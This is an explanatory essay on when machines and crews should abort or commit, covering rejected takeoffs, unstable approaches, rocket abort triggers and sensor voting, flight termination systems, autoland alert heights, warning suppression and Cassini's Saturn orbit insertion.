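In 1993, after a run of takeoff accidents, the FAA and the aviation industry released the *Takeoff Safety Training Aid*. Boeing led the development of this package of written guidance and video, and the FAA recommended it to airlines. Van Es found that the rate per takeoff of accidents and serious incidents involving aborts after V1 was 25 percent lower after the release than before it.

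The training may have contributed, but engines also became more reliable, tyres and maintenance improved, and newer aircraft suppressed minor warnings during takeoff. All the large US airlines adopted the training material within a few years, while airlines elsewhere took parts of it and turboprop operators may have taken none. In van Es's brief survey of some European airline pilots, the training aid no longer seemed well known.

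Chance could also explain some of the fall. With 63 cases before and 72 after, a rough 95 percent range for the change runs from a fall of 47 percent to a rise of 5 percent, treating the number of takeoffs as exact. The training was meant to prevent unwarranted aborts in particular, so their share should have dropped if it worked, but it barely changed. A better test would compare airlines that adopted the material early with those that adopted it late or not at all, but van Es gives only a combined rate.

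### How long pilots take to react

A crew can decide before V1 to abort but not begin the abort until after V1. This happened in 17 percent of van Es's cases in the earlier period and 11 percent in the later one. In the rest, the crew decided after V1.

Delay probably matters more than those percentages suggest, because a crew may notice a problem well before V1 but take too long to decide whether to abort. In one accident in the FAA's set, the crew felt a vibration at 120 knots. It grew worse, the captain took control, and the abort began just after V1, four to eight seconds after the vibration started. Two tyres had failed. The aircraft left the runway at 35 knots and stopped with its nose in a swamp.

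Van Es cites two simulator studies of reaction times. In 1970, Qantas tested pilots who did not know that an engine would fail just before V1. Somebody called out the failure within two seconds in 86 percent of the trials. The pilot acted on the call within two seconds in 65 percent of the trials, but took more than four seconds in 17 percent. In a 2003 study at Cranfield University, Harris and Khan gave experienced airline pilots the call to abort at various speeds. The pilots' average reaction time fell as the speed rose, then increased again near V1, where they had the least time to react.

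Results from five real accidents were similar. The crews took between 0.8 and 4 seconds, 2.8 on average, to take their first action after recognising the problem. An aircraft gaining 4 knots per second would speed up by about 11 knots in 2.8 seconds. The average falls within OPSGROUP's range of two to four seconds and is well above the one-second minimum used to calculate stopping distances. However, crews who have had accidents are probably slower than most, so the average for all crews may be lower.

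Handing over control can add to the delay. At many airlines, only the captain may call and carry out an abort, so if the first officer is flying, the captain has to take over first. The policy comes partly from a 1992 Boeing simulator study, in which crews stopped with the least runway left when the first officer both called and carried out the abort. There were only six such trials, and an experienced captain played the first officer. Boeing later tested a large group of pilots from one airline, including real first officers, and became more confident in the policy.

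### The Gatwick abort of June 2024

Pilots sometimes begin a late abort without deciding to. On 28 June 2024, a British Airways Boeing 777 was taking off from London Gatwick for Vancouver. At V1, the co-pilot should have moved their left hand from the thrust levers to the control column. Instead, the co-pilot pulled the levers back, briefly pushed them forward again, and then aborted about 2 knots later. The AAIB, which investigates air accidents in Britain, treated this as an action slip, an unintended movement during a familiar routine. The co-pilot was experienced on the aircraft and could not explain the movement.

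The aircraft stopped with about 700 metres of runway left, according to Masson's *Any rejected takeoff from above V1 is a potential overrun (SKYbrary article)*. Firefighters put out a fire in the brakes. BBC's *Plane caught fire as pilot confused left and right* reports that 347 people were on board, and that the airport closed the runway for 50 minutes and cancelled 23 departures. A late abort can therefore cause damage and disruption even when the aircraft stops on the runway.

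Better knowledge of V1 would not have prevented this, because the co-pilot was not trying to decide anything. The AAIB suggests that pilots may benefit from mentally rehearsing their hand movements, especially after time off from flying.

### Approaches that crews should have abandoned

Most airlines require crews to abandon the landing and go around if the approach is unstable, meaning that the aircraft is outside the airline's limits at or below a set height. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, estimates that 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches are unstable and that crews go around in only about 3 percent of those. The figures come from work published in or before 2011, so current rates may differ.

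Blajev and Curtis cite a study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which aircraft ran off the end or side of the runway. The study concluded that a go-around could have prevented 83 percent of them. Blajev and Curtis apply that percentage to every approach and landing accident and calculate that going around could prevent 54 percent of all airline accidents. If the 83 percent holds only for excursions, which were about a third of all accidents, the figure is nearer 27 percent. Both estimates assume that the go-around itself would have gone well.

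To find out why crews carry on, the Foundation commissioned a survey from The Presage Group, a consultancy, which asked 2,340 pilots to recall their last unstable approach or go-around. To compare the circumstances more fairly, the researchers randomly chose which event to ask about when a pilot had experienced both. The answers still relied on memory, and a pilot who has broken a safety rule may remember the conditions as milder than they were.

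The project found that pilots had little awareness of the risks of landing from an unstable approach and did not communicate well in the cockpit about whether to go around. They also considered the criteria unrealistic for everyday flying. Managers did not see the problem as a serious risk and did little about it. In a parallel survey of airline managers, only 164 of the 880 people who visited the website finished the questionnaire. Blajev and Curtis take this as further evidence that managers lacked interest, though the low completion rate also makes the managers' answers less reliable.

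### Whether the landing rule is too strict

If 97 percent of crews ignore a rule, the rule may be flawed. The FAA counted about 18 million flights a year by Western-built jets in the early 2000s. If 4 percent of their approaches were unstable, that would be 720,000 a year, and only a tiny fraction can have ended in an accident. A pilot who lands from an unstable approach will almost always avoid an accident, and will then have less reason to go around the next time.

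But landing from an unstable approach is much riskier than landing from a stable one. According to Blajev and Curtis, nearly half of landing excursions followed an unstable approach. If only about 4 percent of approaches are unstable, landing from one is roughly 20 times as likely to end in an excursion as landing from a stable one. Part of the difference may come from gusty winds or slippery runways, which can cause both the unstable approach and the excursion. The pilots could still be right that most of these landings are safe, and the Foundation could be right that too many crews attempt them.

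Going around also has risks, including loss of control. Crews reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. If every crew obeyed the rule, go-arounds would rise from about 120 to about 4,000 per 100,000 approaches, and at the same rate about 400 would be potentially hazardous. Most of these would be far less serious than running off a runway, but they would still be a reason to avoid go-arounds that do little to reduce the risk of landing.

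Blajev and Curtis accept that parts of the Foundation's guidance may lead crews to abandon approaches that carry very little risk. They want airlines to separate the question of whether an approach is stable from the question of whether the crew should go around, which the current rule combines. Separating them would also help with excursions that follow a stable approach, where the aircraft becomes unstable only during the landing. A crew who have passed the last stability check may think the decision has already been made, although they can often still go around. The project's reviewers recommended an operational trial before the Foundation formally adopted new criteria.

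In another part of the survey, the researchers described an approach, randomly varying the wind and the runway's length and slipperiness, and asked how far the aircraft would have to stray before the pilot would go around. They wanted to find where the pilots' limits differed from the airlines'. Blajev and Curtis expect pilots to ignore a limit they don't believe is dangerous to cross. Airlines could respond by changing the limit or by showing pilots why it matters, but they can't tell which is needed from the low compliance rate alone.

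### What has been automated

Manufacturers have automated several steps around these decisions. On some aircraft, a recorded voice calls "V1", so the call does not depend on a busy pilot. At Gatwick, the automatic call worked, but the co-pilot responded with the wrong movement. Many airliners also have an autobrake setting for takeoff, which applies full braking when the crew close the throttles at high speed. This saves time only after the crew have decided to stop.

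For landings, Blajev and Curtis think that automatic alerts for unstable approaches and landings could be the most effective single measure. Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft maker, has developed a related system that warns crews when they risk running off the end of the runway, though the crew still have to act on the warning. Small neural networks produce the warnings in real time. According to ANAC, Brazil's civil aviation authority, these networks are frozen, so they do not keep learning in service. Aviacionaldia's *Embraer E-Jet E2 Aircraft Receive EASA Certification for ROAAS Technology* (2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved the system in July 2026.

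Embraer has also automated part of the takeoff. The pilots keep the aircraft straight on the runway, and at the right speed the system raises the nose and controls pitch and bank through the initial climb. On 30 November 2026, Embraer announced that ANAC had certified the system for the E195-E2 passenger jet, according to AVweb's *Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification*. Embraer describes this as the first certification of such a system on a commercial aircraft.

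In early December 2026, the approval applied only in Brazil. The FAA had proposed special requirements on 27 October because its existing rules assume that a human raises the nose. Under the proposal, AVweb's *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System* reports, errors in the system's timing could not lengthen the published takeoff distance by more than 1 percent with both engines working, or at all after an engine failure. The comment period closed on 27 November. Final requirements would still not amount to FAA approval, and EASA would have to validate the system before European airlines could use it. Embraer's announcement gave no date for entry into service, according to The Rio Times' *Embraer Wins Approval for Automatic Takeoff* (2026).

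With Embraer's automatic takeoff system, pilots almost certainly still decide whether to abort. The system acts only when the aircraft is fast enough to raise its nose. V1 can't be higher than that speed, so the crew should already have decided by then. In FlightGlobal's *Embraer underlines safety aspects of automatic rotation and take-off system*, Embraer's Luis Carlos Affonso calls the standard operating procedures "absolutely the same", with the usual speed calls. After a single failure, the system disconnects and the pilots fly the takeoff by hand.

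The system could still affect late aborts indirectly. Its main commercial attraction is that a more precise takeoff needs less runway, so an airline can load more fuel or passengers. Air Data News' *Embraer nears certification of world's first automatic takeoff system* reports Embraer's estimate that this adds about 350 nautical miles (650 kilometres) of range from London City Airport, whose runway is about 1,500 metres long. But raising the nose more precisely does not help an aircraft stop. If an airline uses the gain to carry more weight, the aircraft will have less spare runway at V1, and a crew who abort late will be less likely to stop in time.

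## How sure a system should be before it aborts

A pilot who hears a loud bang near V1 has to judge from mixed signs whether the aircraft can still fly. An automatic system has equally uncertain evidence, but its designer has to decide in advance how probable a real fault must be for the system to abort. That threshold depends on how much harm a needless abort would do and how much harm continuing with a real fault would do.

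### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability, given everything the system has measured, that a real fault makes it dangerous to continue. Let A be the loss from a false abort and B the loss from a missed one. Assume for now that a justified abort causes no loss.

A system that aborts pays A only if there is no fault, so its expected cost is (1 − p)A. A system that continues pays B only if there is a fault, so its expected cost is pB. Aborting is cheaper when (1 − p)A is less than pB, which rearranges to

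p > A/(A + B)

The threshold for aborting depends only on how bad a missed abort is relative to a false one. If crushing a worker's hand is 10,000 times as bad as spoiling a piece of metal, a power press should stop whenever the chance that a hand is between the dies exceeds about 1 in 10,000. If a missed abort is only nine times as bad as a false one, the threshold is 10 percent. It is 50 percent when the two errors are equally bad, and 90 percent when a false abort is nine times as bad as a missed one. The threshold rises as aborting becomes more dangerous, which is why pilots should stop readily at 80 knots but very reluctantly above V1.

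A justified abort is rarely free. If it costs C, the rule becomes

p > A/(A + B − C)

The threshold is now higher, because aborting during a real fault saves only B − C. If C is as large as B, the threshold is 1 and the system should never abort, since its fallback is no better than the fault.

Suppose a missed abort on a crewed rocket always kills the crew, and any abort, needed or not, kills them with probability r. If only the crew's lives count, A and C are both r and B is 1, so the threshold is r. The crew should leave as soon as staying is more likely to kill them than aborting. If r is 5 percent and losing the mission is a tenth as bad as losing the crew, the threshold rises from 5 to about 14 percent.

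In *Launch Vehicle Abort Analysis for Failures Leading to Loss of Control*, Hanson, Hill and Beard count risks similarly for Ares I, a crewed rocket that NASA was developing until 2010. Their formula for the share of flights that kill the crew includes missed aborts, as well as false and justified aborts that the crew do not survive.

### Why most alarms can be false

A system cannot measure p directly. It has to infer p from an alarm, and the result depends heavily on how common faults are.

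If a machine has a fault once in 10,000 runs, a million runs will include 100 faults. A monitor that catches 99 percent of faults and gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of healthy runs will catch 99 of those faults and give about 1,000 false alarms in the 999,900 healthy runs. Only 99 of its roughly 1,100 alarms, or 9 percent, will be real.

A power press should still stop for a 9 percent chance of a hand between the dies. But if a missed abort is only five times as bad as a false one, the threshold is about 17 percent, and the system should not abort on a 9 percent chance alone.

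Detecting more faults would barely increase the share of alarms that are real. Even if the monitor caught every fault, that share would be only about 9 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent would raise it to about 50 percent.

The designer could also add a second, independent monitor that performs equally well. It would confirm about 98 of the 99 real alarms but only one of the 1,000 false ones, so when both monitors give an alarm, there is a 99 percent chance of a real fault. But a system that waits for both alarms will miss two faults in every 100 instead of one.

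### Voting among sensors

Suppose a system has three independent sensors, each of which reports a fault on 1 percent of healthy runs and misses 1 percent of real faults. The designer can choose how many sensors must report a fault before the system aborts.

| Rule for aborting | False aborts, per healthy run | Missed aborts, per fault |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor fitted | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
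| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

Suppose a system has three sensors, each of which is right 99 percent of the time and errs independently of the others. If any one sensor can trigger an abort, the system avoids a false abort only when all three are right, which happens 0.99³, or 97.03 percent, of the time. If all three must agree before the system aborts, it makes a necessary abort with the same probability. If two of the three must agree, the system errs only when at least two sensors are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent.

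Two-of-three voting produces fewer false aborts and fewer missed aborts than a single sensor, but false aborts are still much more frequent than missed ones. If one run in 10,000 has a fault, a false abort would occur about once in 3,400 runs and a missed abort about once in 34 million.

Systems can also combine readings without a vote. In *Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*, Melcher, Cruz and colleagues analyse a rocket that should abort when the pressure in a tank falls below 25 pounds per square inch (psi). Each flight computer averages four sensor readings. At a healthy pressure of 40 psi, one sensor that fails to zero lowers the average to 30, which does not trigger an abort. But if the real pressure has fallen to 20 psi and one sensor sticks at its maximum of 60, the average is again 30, and the computer does not abort when it should. The design can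 therefore tolerate one sensor that fails low, but not one that fails high. Using a middle value instead of the average would remove this weakness.

### What shared causes do to the figures

The voting table assumes that the sensors fail independently. In practice, they may share a power supply, a badly fitted connector or a design fault, or be exposed to the same vibration.

Suppose that a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a cause that affects all three sensors at once. All three are then wrong 0.1 percent of the time, and no voting rule can correct this. The error rate for two-of-three voting rises from 0.03 to about 0.12 percent, and the one-in-a-million figures in the table rise to about one in a thousand. Adding more sensors of the same kind would not bring them below that level.

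In the tank-pressure example, the leading causes of false and missed aborts all make several components fail together, and the chance of separate random failures is negligible. The listed causes give a false-abort probability of about 1 in 1.8 million for a ten-minute ascent. About 86 percent of that comes from flight computers failing together, mostly because of hardware faults. Melcher and colleagues used a mixture of published and invented failure rates, so the proportions are more useful than the total.

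They also added software that discards suspicious sensor readings. It made none of the leading causes on their original list less likely, and it added several new ones. They had deliberately assumed a pessimistic failure rate for the software, but any check on the sensors adds a component that can fail.

### NASA's comparison of abort triggers

An abort trigger on a crewed rocket is a measurement or set of measurements that makes the computers start the escape. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Fussell and Rahaman (2018) compared several designs for NASA using made-up but realistic failure rates. They assumed that the main sensor fails once in 100,000 uses. In 85 percent of those failures it sticks low, which hides a fault, and in the rest it sticks high, which causes a false abort. The table gives the expected number of errors per million uses.

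| Design | Missed aborts | False aborts | Either error | Either error, with software failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 8.3 | 1.5 | 10 | 11 |
| Two sensors, either can trigger | 0.59 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Three of four must agree | 1.0 | 0.18 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Independent check added | under 0.001 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.3 |

If two sensors failed independently, both would stick low about once in 14 billion uses. Shared causes raise this to about once in 1.7 million uses, roughly 8,000 times as often.

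Adding a different kind of measurement, such as temperature alongside pressure, almost eliminates missed aborts because the two share few causes of failure. However, either measurement can trigger an abort by mistake, and the software becomes more complicated, so the combined risk is slightly higher than with two identical sensors. Three-of-four voting has the lowest combined risk, though it needs more hardware, and more than half of its remaining risk comes from software.

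The combined columns give both errors equal weight, so they are not a good basis for choosing a design. A missed abort is far worse than a false one, but it can happen only if the rocket has a real fault. Suppose that one flight in 100 has such a fault. On Fussell and Rahaman's sensor figures, the second sensor is worth adding only if a missed abort is at least 20 times as bad as a false one. If faults were ten times rarer, a missed abort would have to be at least 200 times as bad.

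### Certainty takes time

A rocket that is losing control turns faster and faster, so a trigger set at a high turning rate will still detect the failure eventually, but it may do so too late. Because completely missed aborts are unlikely for this kind of failure, Hanson and colleagues see the main trade-off as between false aborts and the crew's chance of escaping.

Engineers simulated many Ares I ascents without failures, varying the winds and vehicle characteristics. They set the abort triggers above the highest turning rates and pointing errors in those simulations, with an added allowance for severe gusts. They then simulated failures at random moments and checked whether the crew capsule could leave before the rocket passed the limits for a safe escape. A designer can use these results to estimate how many more crews would be lost if the triggers were set higher.

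Lo, Breckenridge and Johnson describe in *Application of Fault Management Theory to the Quantitative Selection* how NASA chose abort triggers for the Space Launch System (SLS), its heavy rocket for crew and cargo. An SLS trigger generally needs two measurements, a "detection" and a "confirmation". If healthy and failing rockets often give similar readings, no threshold on that measurement will work well, so Lo and colleagues recommend monitoring something else or adding another measurement.

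NASA also distinguishes faults by urgency. If two main engines shut down, the SLS recommends an immediate abort. If one shuts down too early for the rocket to reach orbit, the SLS sends a warning, and the crew can choose the best time to abort. Waiting for better evidence adds little risk when the rocket is stable.

For urgent faults, engineers still disagree about whether to risk a false abort or a missed one. A false abort could waste a flight costing up to a billion dollars and endanger the programme. Lo and colleagues note that astronauts have so far accepted high risks, and that NASA has not favoured crew safety so strongly as to create a large risk of false aborts.

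One suggested method is to add abort triggers one at a time until a new trigger raises the probability of a false abort by about as much as it raises the probability of saving the crew. Read literally, this rule gives saving a crew no more weight than saving a mission. A designer who valued the crew more highly would keep adding triggers beyond that point. NASA did not use this method for the SLS because it was too complex for the schedule.

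### The Atlas V emergency detection system

The Atlas V began as a satellite launcher, and its operator, United Launch Alliance (ULA), later added an emergency detection system for crewed flights. Dawson and Mosley explain in *Commercial Crew Abort System Design Evolution and Validation* that ULA could monitor either the causes of failures, such as a faulty valve, or their effects, such as the wrong pressure in a tank. Detecting the cause gives the crew more time, but a rocket has too many valves, pipes and fittings to monitor them all, and the instruments would make it too heavy to fly.

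ULA combined the two approaches. The system monitors the rocket's acceleration and turning rates, tank pressures, the first-stage engine's pump speeds, and communication between the computers. Where possible, it uses sensors that already help control the rocket. These are more reliable than ordinary monitoring sensors, and if they show a serious problem, the rocket probably cannot continue anyway.

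No single reading can cause an abort. Dawson and Mosley compare acting on one abnormal temperature to jumping out of a car at 75 miles (120 kilometres) per hour because the tyre-pressure light has come on. A driver would first check for noise or vibration. ULA also required that no single fault in the detection system prevent a necessary abort or cause a false one.

ULA classifies a false abort as catastrophic for the crew. Nobody has tested such an abort, and it could leave the spacecraft in a condition it was not designed to survive. Taken literally, this classification makes a false abort as bad as a missed one and puts the threshold for aborting at 50 percent or more. Escape systems should save most crews, so the right threshold is probably lower, but the classification explains why ULA insists on confirmation.

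ULA does not monitor the solid-fuel boosters directly. No reliable warning sign appears early enough for a safe abort, and a solid booster cannot be turned off. The system detects a booster failure only from the rocket's motion, when there may be little time left to abort.

The Saturn V had much simpler automatic triggers. During the first stage, the automatic system would abort if the rocket turned too fast or two engines lost thrust. Lightning struck Apollo 12 twice during ascent, and the electrical systems reported many faults. The rocket stayed on course, so the automatic system did not abort, and the crew went on to land on the Moon. A trigger based on electrical warnings alone might have ended the mission.

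### The Soyuz abort of October 2018

On 11 October 2018, a Soyuz rocket took off for the International Space Station with Alexey Ovchinin and Nick Hague on board. About two minutes into the flight, the four boosters around the core should have dropped away, but one struck the core. According to ESA's *The type of sensor that caused the malfunction during launch* (2018), a Russian state commission found that a damaged separation sensor had caused the failure. When a booster separates properly, its sensor opens a valve that releases gas.

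SpaceNews puts the collision at about 119 seconds after liftoff. NASASpaceFlight's *Soyuz MS-10 abort caused by sensor failure at booster separation* (2018) reports that the spacecraft's computer commanded the abort at 121.57 seconds and the spacecraft pulled free 0.05 seconds later. The rocket had jettisoned its escape tower seconds earlier, so motors on the shroud around the spacecraft pulled it away, and both men landed safely.

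According to NASASpaceFlight, the computer triggered the escape because the collision had pushed the rocket more than seven degrees off course, so it was responding to an effect of the failure. Most of the roughly two and a half seconds between the collision and the escape must therefore have passed while the rocket was turning or the computer was detecting the turn. A trigger connected to the separation sensor might have acted sooner, but it would have relied on the part that was damaged.

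SAE International's *Soyuz MS-10 launch abort prompts investigation into booster anomaly* (2018) lists two earlier failed Soyuz launches with crew, in 1975 and 1983. Those two launches and MS-10 all involved real failures. They show that an escape can work, but three cases are far too few to estimate how often the triggers would cause a false abort.

People can also start an abort. NASA's *Ground Initiate Ascent Abort Sequence* requires that ground controllers be able to start one, because they and the crew will probably have more data than the automatic system. Manual aborts help most when a failure develops slowly, unlike the one in the 2018 launch, where a person would have had little chance to act before the automatic system did.

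### Destroying a rocket that strays

Most large rockets also carry a flight termination system, which cuts the engines or breaks the rocket up if it threatens people on the ground. Mobility Engineering Tech's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* reports that US federal launch sites were to require an automated version from 2025, in place of ground staff who sent the command by radio. According to Aerospace America, SpaceX's automated system issued the destruct command by itself on Starship's April 2023 flight, but the termination system did not work as intended, which shows that a correct decision can still end in a missed abort if the equipment fails.

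On an uncrewed rocket, a false termination destroys the vehicle and its cargo, while a missed one could kill people on the ground. The threshold for termination should therefore be low. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that designers of uncrewed systems generally put the most effort into making sure the system destroys the rocket when it needs to. Many unrecoverable software errors can each trigger the rocket's destruction on their own.

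With people on board, a false termination could kill the crew before they can escape. NASA therefore requires that a crewed system tolerate at least one fault without destroying the vehicle. For the firing circuits, NASA (2023) requires that no two faults together can set off the explosives.

If either of two termination units can destroy the rocket, adding the second makes a missed termination less likely but roughly doubles the chance of an accidental one, just as acting on any one of three sensors raises the number of false aborts. Each unit needs its own internal barriers, all of which must fail before it can fire by mistake. US Space Force rules allow one such barrier, the arming switch, to be part of the ground equipment and to be removed once workers have left the launch site, so it protects the workers but not the astronauts.

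A crewed system also has to delay destroying the rocket long enough for the capsule to get clear. During the delay, the place where the rocket would fall keeps moving. If it moves at 2 kilometres per second, a three-second delay means the designer has to set the limit 6 kilometres earlier. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) requires operators to account for such delays when setting the limits. The FAA's rules cover the risk to the public, so protecting the crew needs separate requirements.

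The hardest case is a loss of all tracking data, because the rocket may be flying normally with a broken sensor or may be out of control. Under the FAA's method, the system starts a countdown whose length depends on where the rocket was and how it was moving when the data stopped. If no data return, the system terminates the flight before the rocket could have reached a safety limit. If the rocket was already passing over people, the FAA recommends waiting until a normally flying rocket would no longer endanger them, since termination would drop debris there. The FAA does not allow any limit at which terminating the flight would put the public at greater risk than letting it continue.

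## Faults that arise after the commitment point

After the commitment point, aborting is usually the riskier choice, so engineers design some systems to continue despite a fault that would have made them abort if it had occurred a few seconds earlier. Automatic landing is the best documented example, because regulators have published the rule and the reliability the rule depends on.

### Alert height and decision height

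An airliner with the right equipment can land itself in thick fog. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018) lets US airlines land with as little as 300 feet (91 metres) of runway visual range, roughly the distance a pilot can see along the runway. At 140 knots, the aircraft covers that distance in about 1.3 seconds, so the pilots can't count on taking over by eye if the autopilot fails.

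Landings in the worst visibility need a fail-operational system, which can complete the approach and touchdown after any single component fails. A typical arrangement has three autopilots, so that if one fails, the other two can still check each other.

Each airline sets an alert height for these landings, subject to FAA approval. It can be up to 200 feet (61 metres) above the runway and is usually at least 50 feet (15 metres). If a redundant part of the landing system fails above the alert height, the crew must go around. If it fails below that height, the system can still complete the landing. The crew can still go around for another reason, such as a vehicle on the runway, and the FAA expects the aircraft to be able to do so safely until touchdown. The alert height is therefore a commitment point only for equipment faults, below which going around because of a fault is still possible but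 no longer the safer choice.

A decision height is the height at which the crew must go around unless they can see enough to confirm that the aircraft will touch down in the right place. It applies to fail-passive systems, which, when they fail, do not push the aircraft off its path but may be unable to continue the landing.

| | Fail-operational system | Fail-passive system |
|---|---|---|
| After a single fault | Can complete the landing | Keeps the flight path steady, but may stop guiding the aircraft |
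| Height that applies | Alert height, usually 50 to 200 feet | Decision height, typically at least 50 feet |
| What matters at that height | Whether the redundant equipment is working | Whether the pilot can see enough |
| Fault below that height | Land | Go around, unless the pilot judges that landing is safer |

A fail-operational system that has lost its redundant component may still work as a fail-passive one, and an airline may dispatch an aircraft in that condition. But if the component fails during the approach, above the alert height, the FAA wants the crew to go around rather than switch to the fail-passive rules.

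### The chance of a second fault

Suppose one of two autopilot channels fails with 20 seconds left before touchdown, and the remaining channel fails on average once in 10,000 hours. The chance that it also fails before touchdown is

(20/3,600) × (1/10,000) ≈ 0.0000006

or about 6 in 10 million. Even if a second failure always caused a crash, continuing would be safer as long as a go-around from that height had more than about a 1 in 1.8 million chance of ending in one.

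The risk of a late go-around in fog is hard to measure because such go-arounds are rare. An older circular, the FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category III Landing Weather Minima*, describes the hazards. The aircraft loses more height before it starts to climb, so it may touch the runway. The crew can see little, and the manufacturer must consider how the automatic brakes and speedbrakes will behave if the wheels touch.

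Blajev and Curtis report that about one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome. That figure covers all heights and weather conditions, so the comparison here is rough. If one in 10,000 of those outcomes became an accident, the risk would be 1 in 100,000 per go-around, about 18 times the chance of a second channel failure. The one in 10,000 is a guess, but going around would be the better choice only if the true rate were less than about one-eighteenth of that.

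The case for continuing is weaker higher up, even though a second failure is still unlikely. At 1,000 feet, the aircraft has about 80 seconds left, and the chance of a second failure in that time is only about 2 in a million, but a go-around is much easier from there. The rule for when to continue also affects how many landings take place without a spare channel. On a ten-hour flight, there is about a 0.2 percent chance that one of the two channels fails. If crews continued whenever the first fault came, the second channel would fail in the last 20 seconds before touchdown on about one flight in a billion. If they continued only when the first fault came in those last 20 seconds, both channels would be lost by touchdown on about 3 flights in 10 trillion.

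The difference matters because the FAA requires an unsafe landing to be "extremely improbable", which it defines as a probability of about one in a billion or less (FAA, 1999). If the aircraft always continued the landing, one kind of failure would account for all of that allowed probability.

Both figures assume that the channels fail independently. If 1 percent of channel failures had a cause that disabled both channels, the chance of losing both in the last 20 seconds would rise to about 6 in a billion, or 18,000 times the figure for independent failures. The older FAA circular therefore says that the redundant systems must have no common failure modes.

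### Warnings that aircraft hold back

The same circular covers aircraft that might be unable to go around safely from low altitude after a fault. In that case, the system must be able to complete the landing, and below 100 feet the cockpit indications should not prompt the crew to attempt a go-around.

Manufacturers apply similar reasoning to takeoff. According to van Es, most modern aircraft suppress some system warnings from about 80 knots until they reach 1,500 feet (457 metres). This prevents crews from aborting at high speed because they have misread a minor fault. Crews should therefore take seriously any warning that does appear. The FAA recommends, in its guidance on cockpit alerts, suppressing an alert when responding to it or being distracted by it could lead the crew to cause a hazard. The manufacturer must show that the suppression does not harm safety.

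The Airbus A330 suppresses even the engine fire warning from V1 until 15 seconds after liftoff, as the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) explains in *Airspeed indication failure on take-off involving Airbus A330, 9M-MTK* (2022). The crew should continue the takeoff with or without the warning, so the warning could not improve their decision and might provoke a late abort. However, suppressing it means they start dealing with a fire a little later.

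Suppression does more harm when it hides a fault that the crew could have acted on in time. The ATSB investigated a Malaysia Airlines flight that left Brisbane on 18 July 2018 with 229 people on board. An engineer had covered its three airspeed probes to keep wasps out, and nobody removed the covers. At about 50 knots, a red flag replaced the airspeed on both pilots' displays, but no alarm sounded. By the time the pilots responded, they were going too fast to stop safely. They took off without valid airspeed readings, then used a backup display to return and land.

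The A330 suppressed its alert for disagreement between airspeed sources during takeoff. Another alert was available above 80 knots but worked only if all three airspeed readings were above 30 knots, which they were not. The ATSB concluded that the relevant alerts were either unavailable or not prominent enough. Airbus told investigators that pilots could detect all known causes of unreliable airspeed before 100 knots, when they can still stop safely.

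Airbus has since developed a modification that compares airspeed with ground speed. According to ATSB (2022, later updated), a difference of more than 30 knots now triggers a chime and a message when the aircraft is moving below 80 knots. Above 80 knots, the aircraft still suppresses the alert until liftoff or 1,500 feet. An aircraft gaining 4 knots per second takes five seconds to accelerate from 80 to 100 knots, and during that time the crew must notice any new airspeed fault without an alert.

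If several airspeed sources are wrong, the flight controls also switch to a mode with fewer automatic protections. Above 80 knots, the crew receive no alert about this switch until the aircraft reaches 1,500 feet. The ATSB was satisfied with the change and closed the issue in July 2025. Airbus expected to offer the change for the A330-300, the model involved at Brisbane, in late 2026.

Airbus' *Unreliable Airspeed at Takeoff* (2021) reported a growing number of unreliable airspeed events during takeoff from the beginning of 2020. Air Pilots' safety briefing note *Rejected Take Offs* (2025) warns that crews sometimes continue takeoffs they should have rejected. Suppressing warnings reduces unnecessary aborts, but it can also cause crews to miss necessary ones.

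### Entering orbit around Saturn

A spacecraft can normally respond to a fault by stopping what it is doing, entering a low-power safe mode and waiting for instructions. But if the fault occurs when it has to fire its engine to enter orbit, waiting may lose the mission.

NASA's Cassini spacecraft reached Saturn on 30 June 2004, Pacific time. It had to fire its engine for 96 minutes to slow down by about 1,400 miles (2,250 kilometres) per hour. Harwood (2004) reported in *Cassini 'go' for Saturn orbit insertion burn* that the $3.3 billion spacecraft would fly past Saturn into a useless orbit around the Sun if the burn failed or ended too soon.

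Controllers on Earth could not have corrected a fault during Cassini's Saturn orbit insertion burn, so the spacecraft had to handle any fault itself. The *Cassini Saturn Orbit Insertion Timeline* gives the signal travel time from the spacecraft to Earth as 83 minutes. A fault report and a reply would together have taken 2 hours and 46 minutes, far longer than the burn.

NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995) describes how its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) designs spacecraft to respond to faults. Normally, the automatic responses should put the spacecraft in a state that is safe for about two weeks. During a critical event, such as entering orbit, they should make sure the event is completed, which takes priority over the spacecraft's safety. Engineers may disable some monitors or responses so that a false fault signal can't interrupt the event. If one faulty sensor could trigger one of the most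 disruptive responses, such as cancelling a critical sequence, NASA wants independent detections to agree first.

The spacecraft still responds to faults that would stop the burn. If Cassini's engine had shut down early, the computer would have switched to a spare and continued braking, according to Spaceflight Now. Some other protections also have to stay on, because the faults they guard against could destroy the spacecraft before the burn is finished. Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, gives the example of a valve that fails to close after the fuel tanks are repressurised. The pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the measurements reached Earth.

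To keep other activity from interfering, engineers also activated the critical sequence eight days before the burn and kept the spacecraft's activity to a minimum from then on. Cassini entered orbit on its main engine, so the burn did not test the switch to the spare.

### Fire in a railway tunnel

On most passenger trains, pulling the emergency handle applies the brakes. In a tunnel fire, this can trap people in smoke far from an exit. Many trains that use long tunnels therefore have an emergency brake override. When a passenger pulls the handle, the driver receives an alarm and can hold off the brakes until the train is out of the tunnel or at a place where people can escape.

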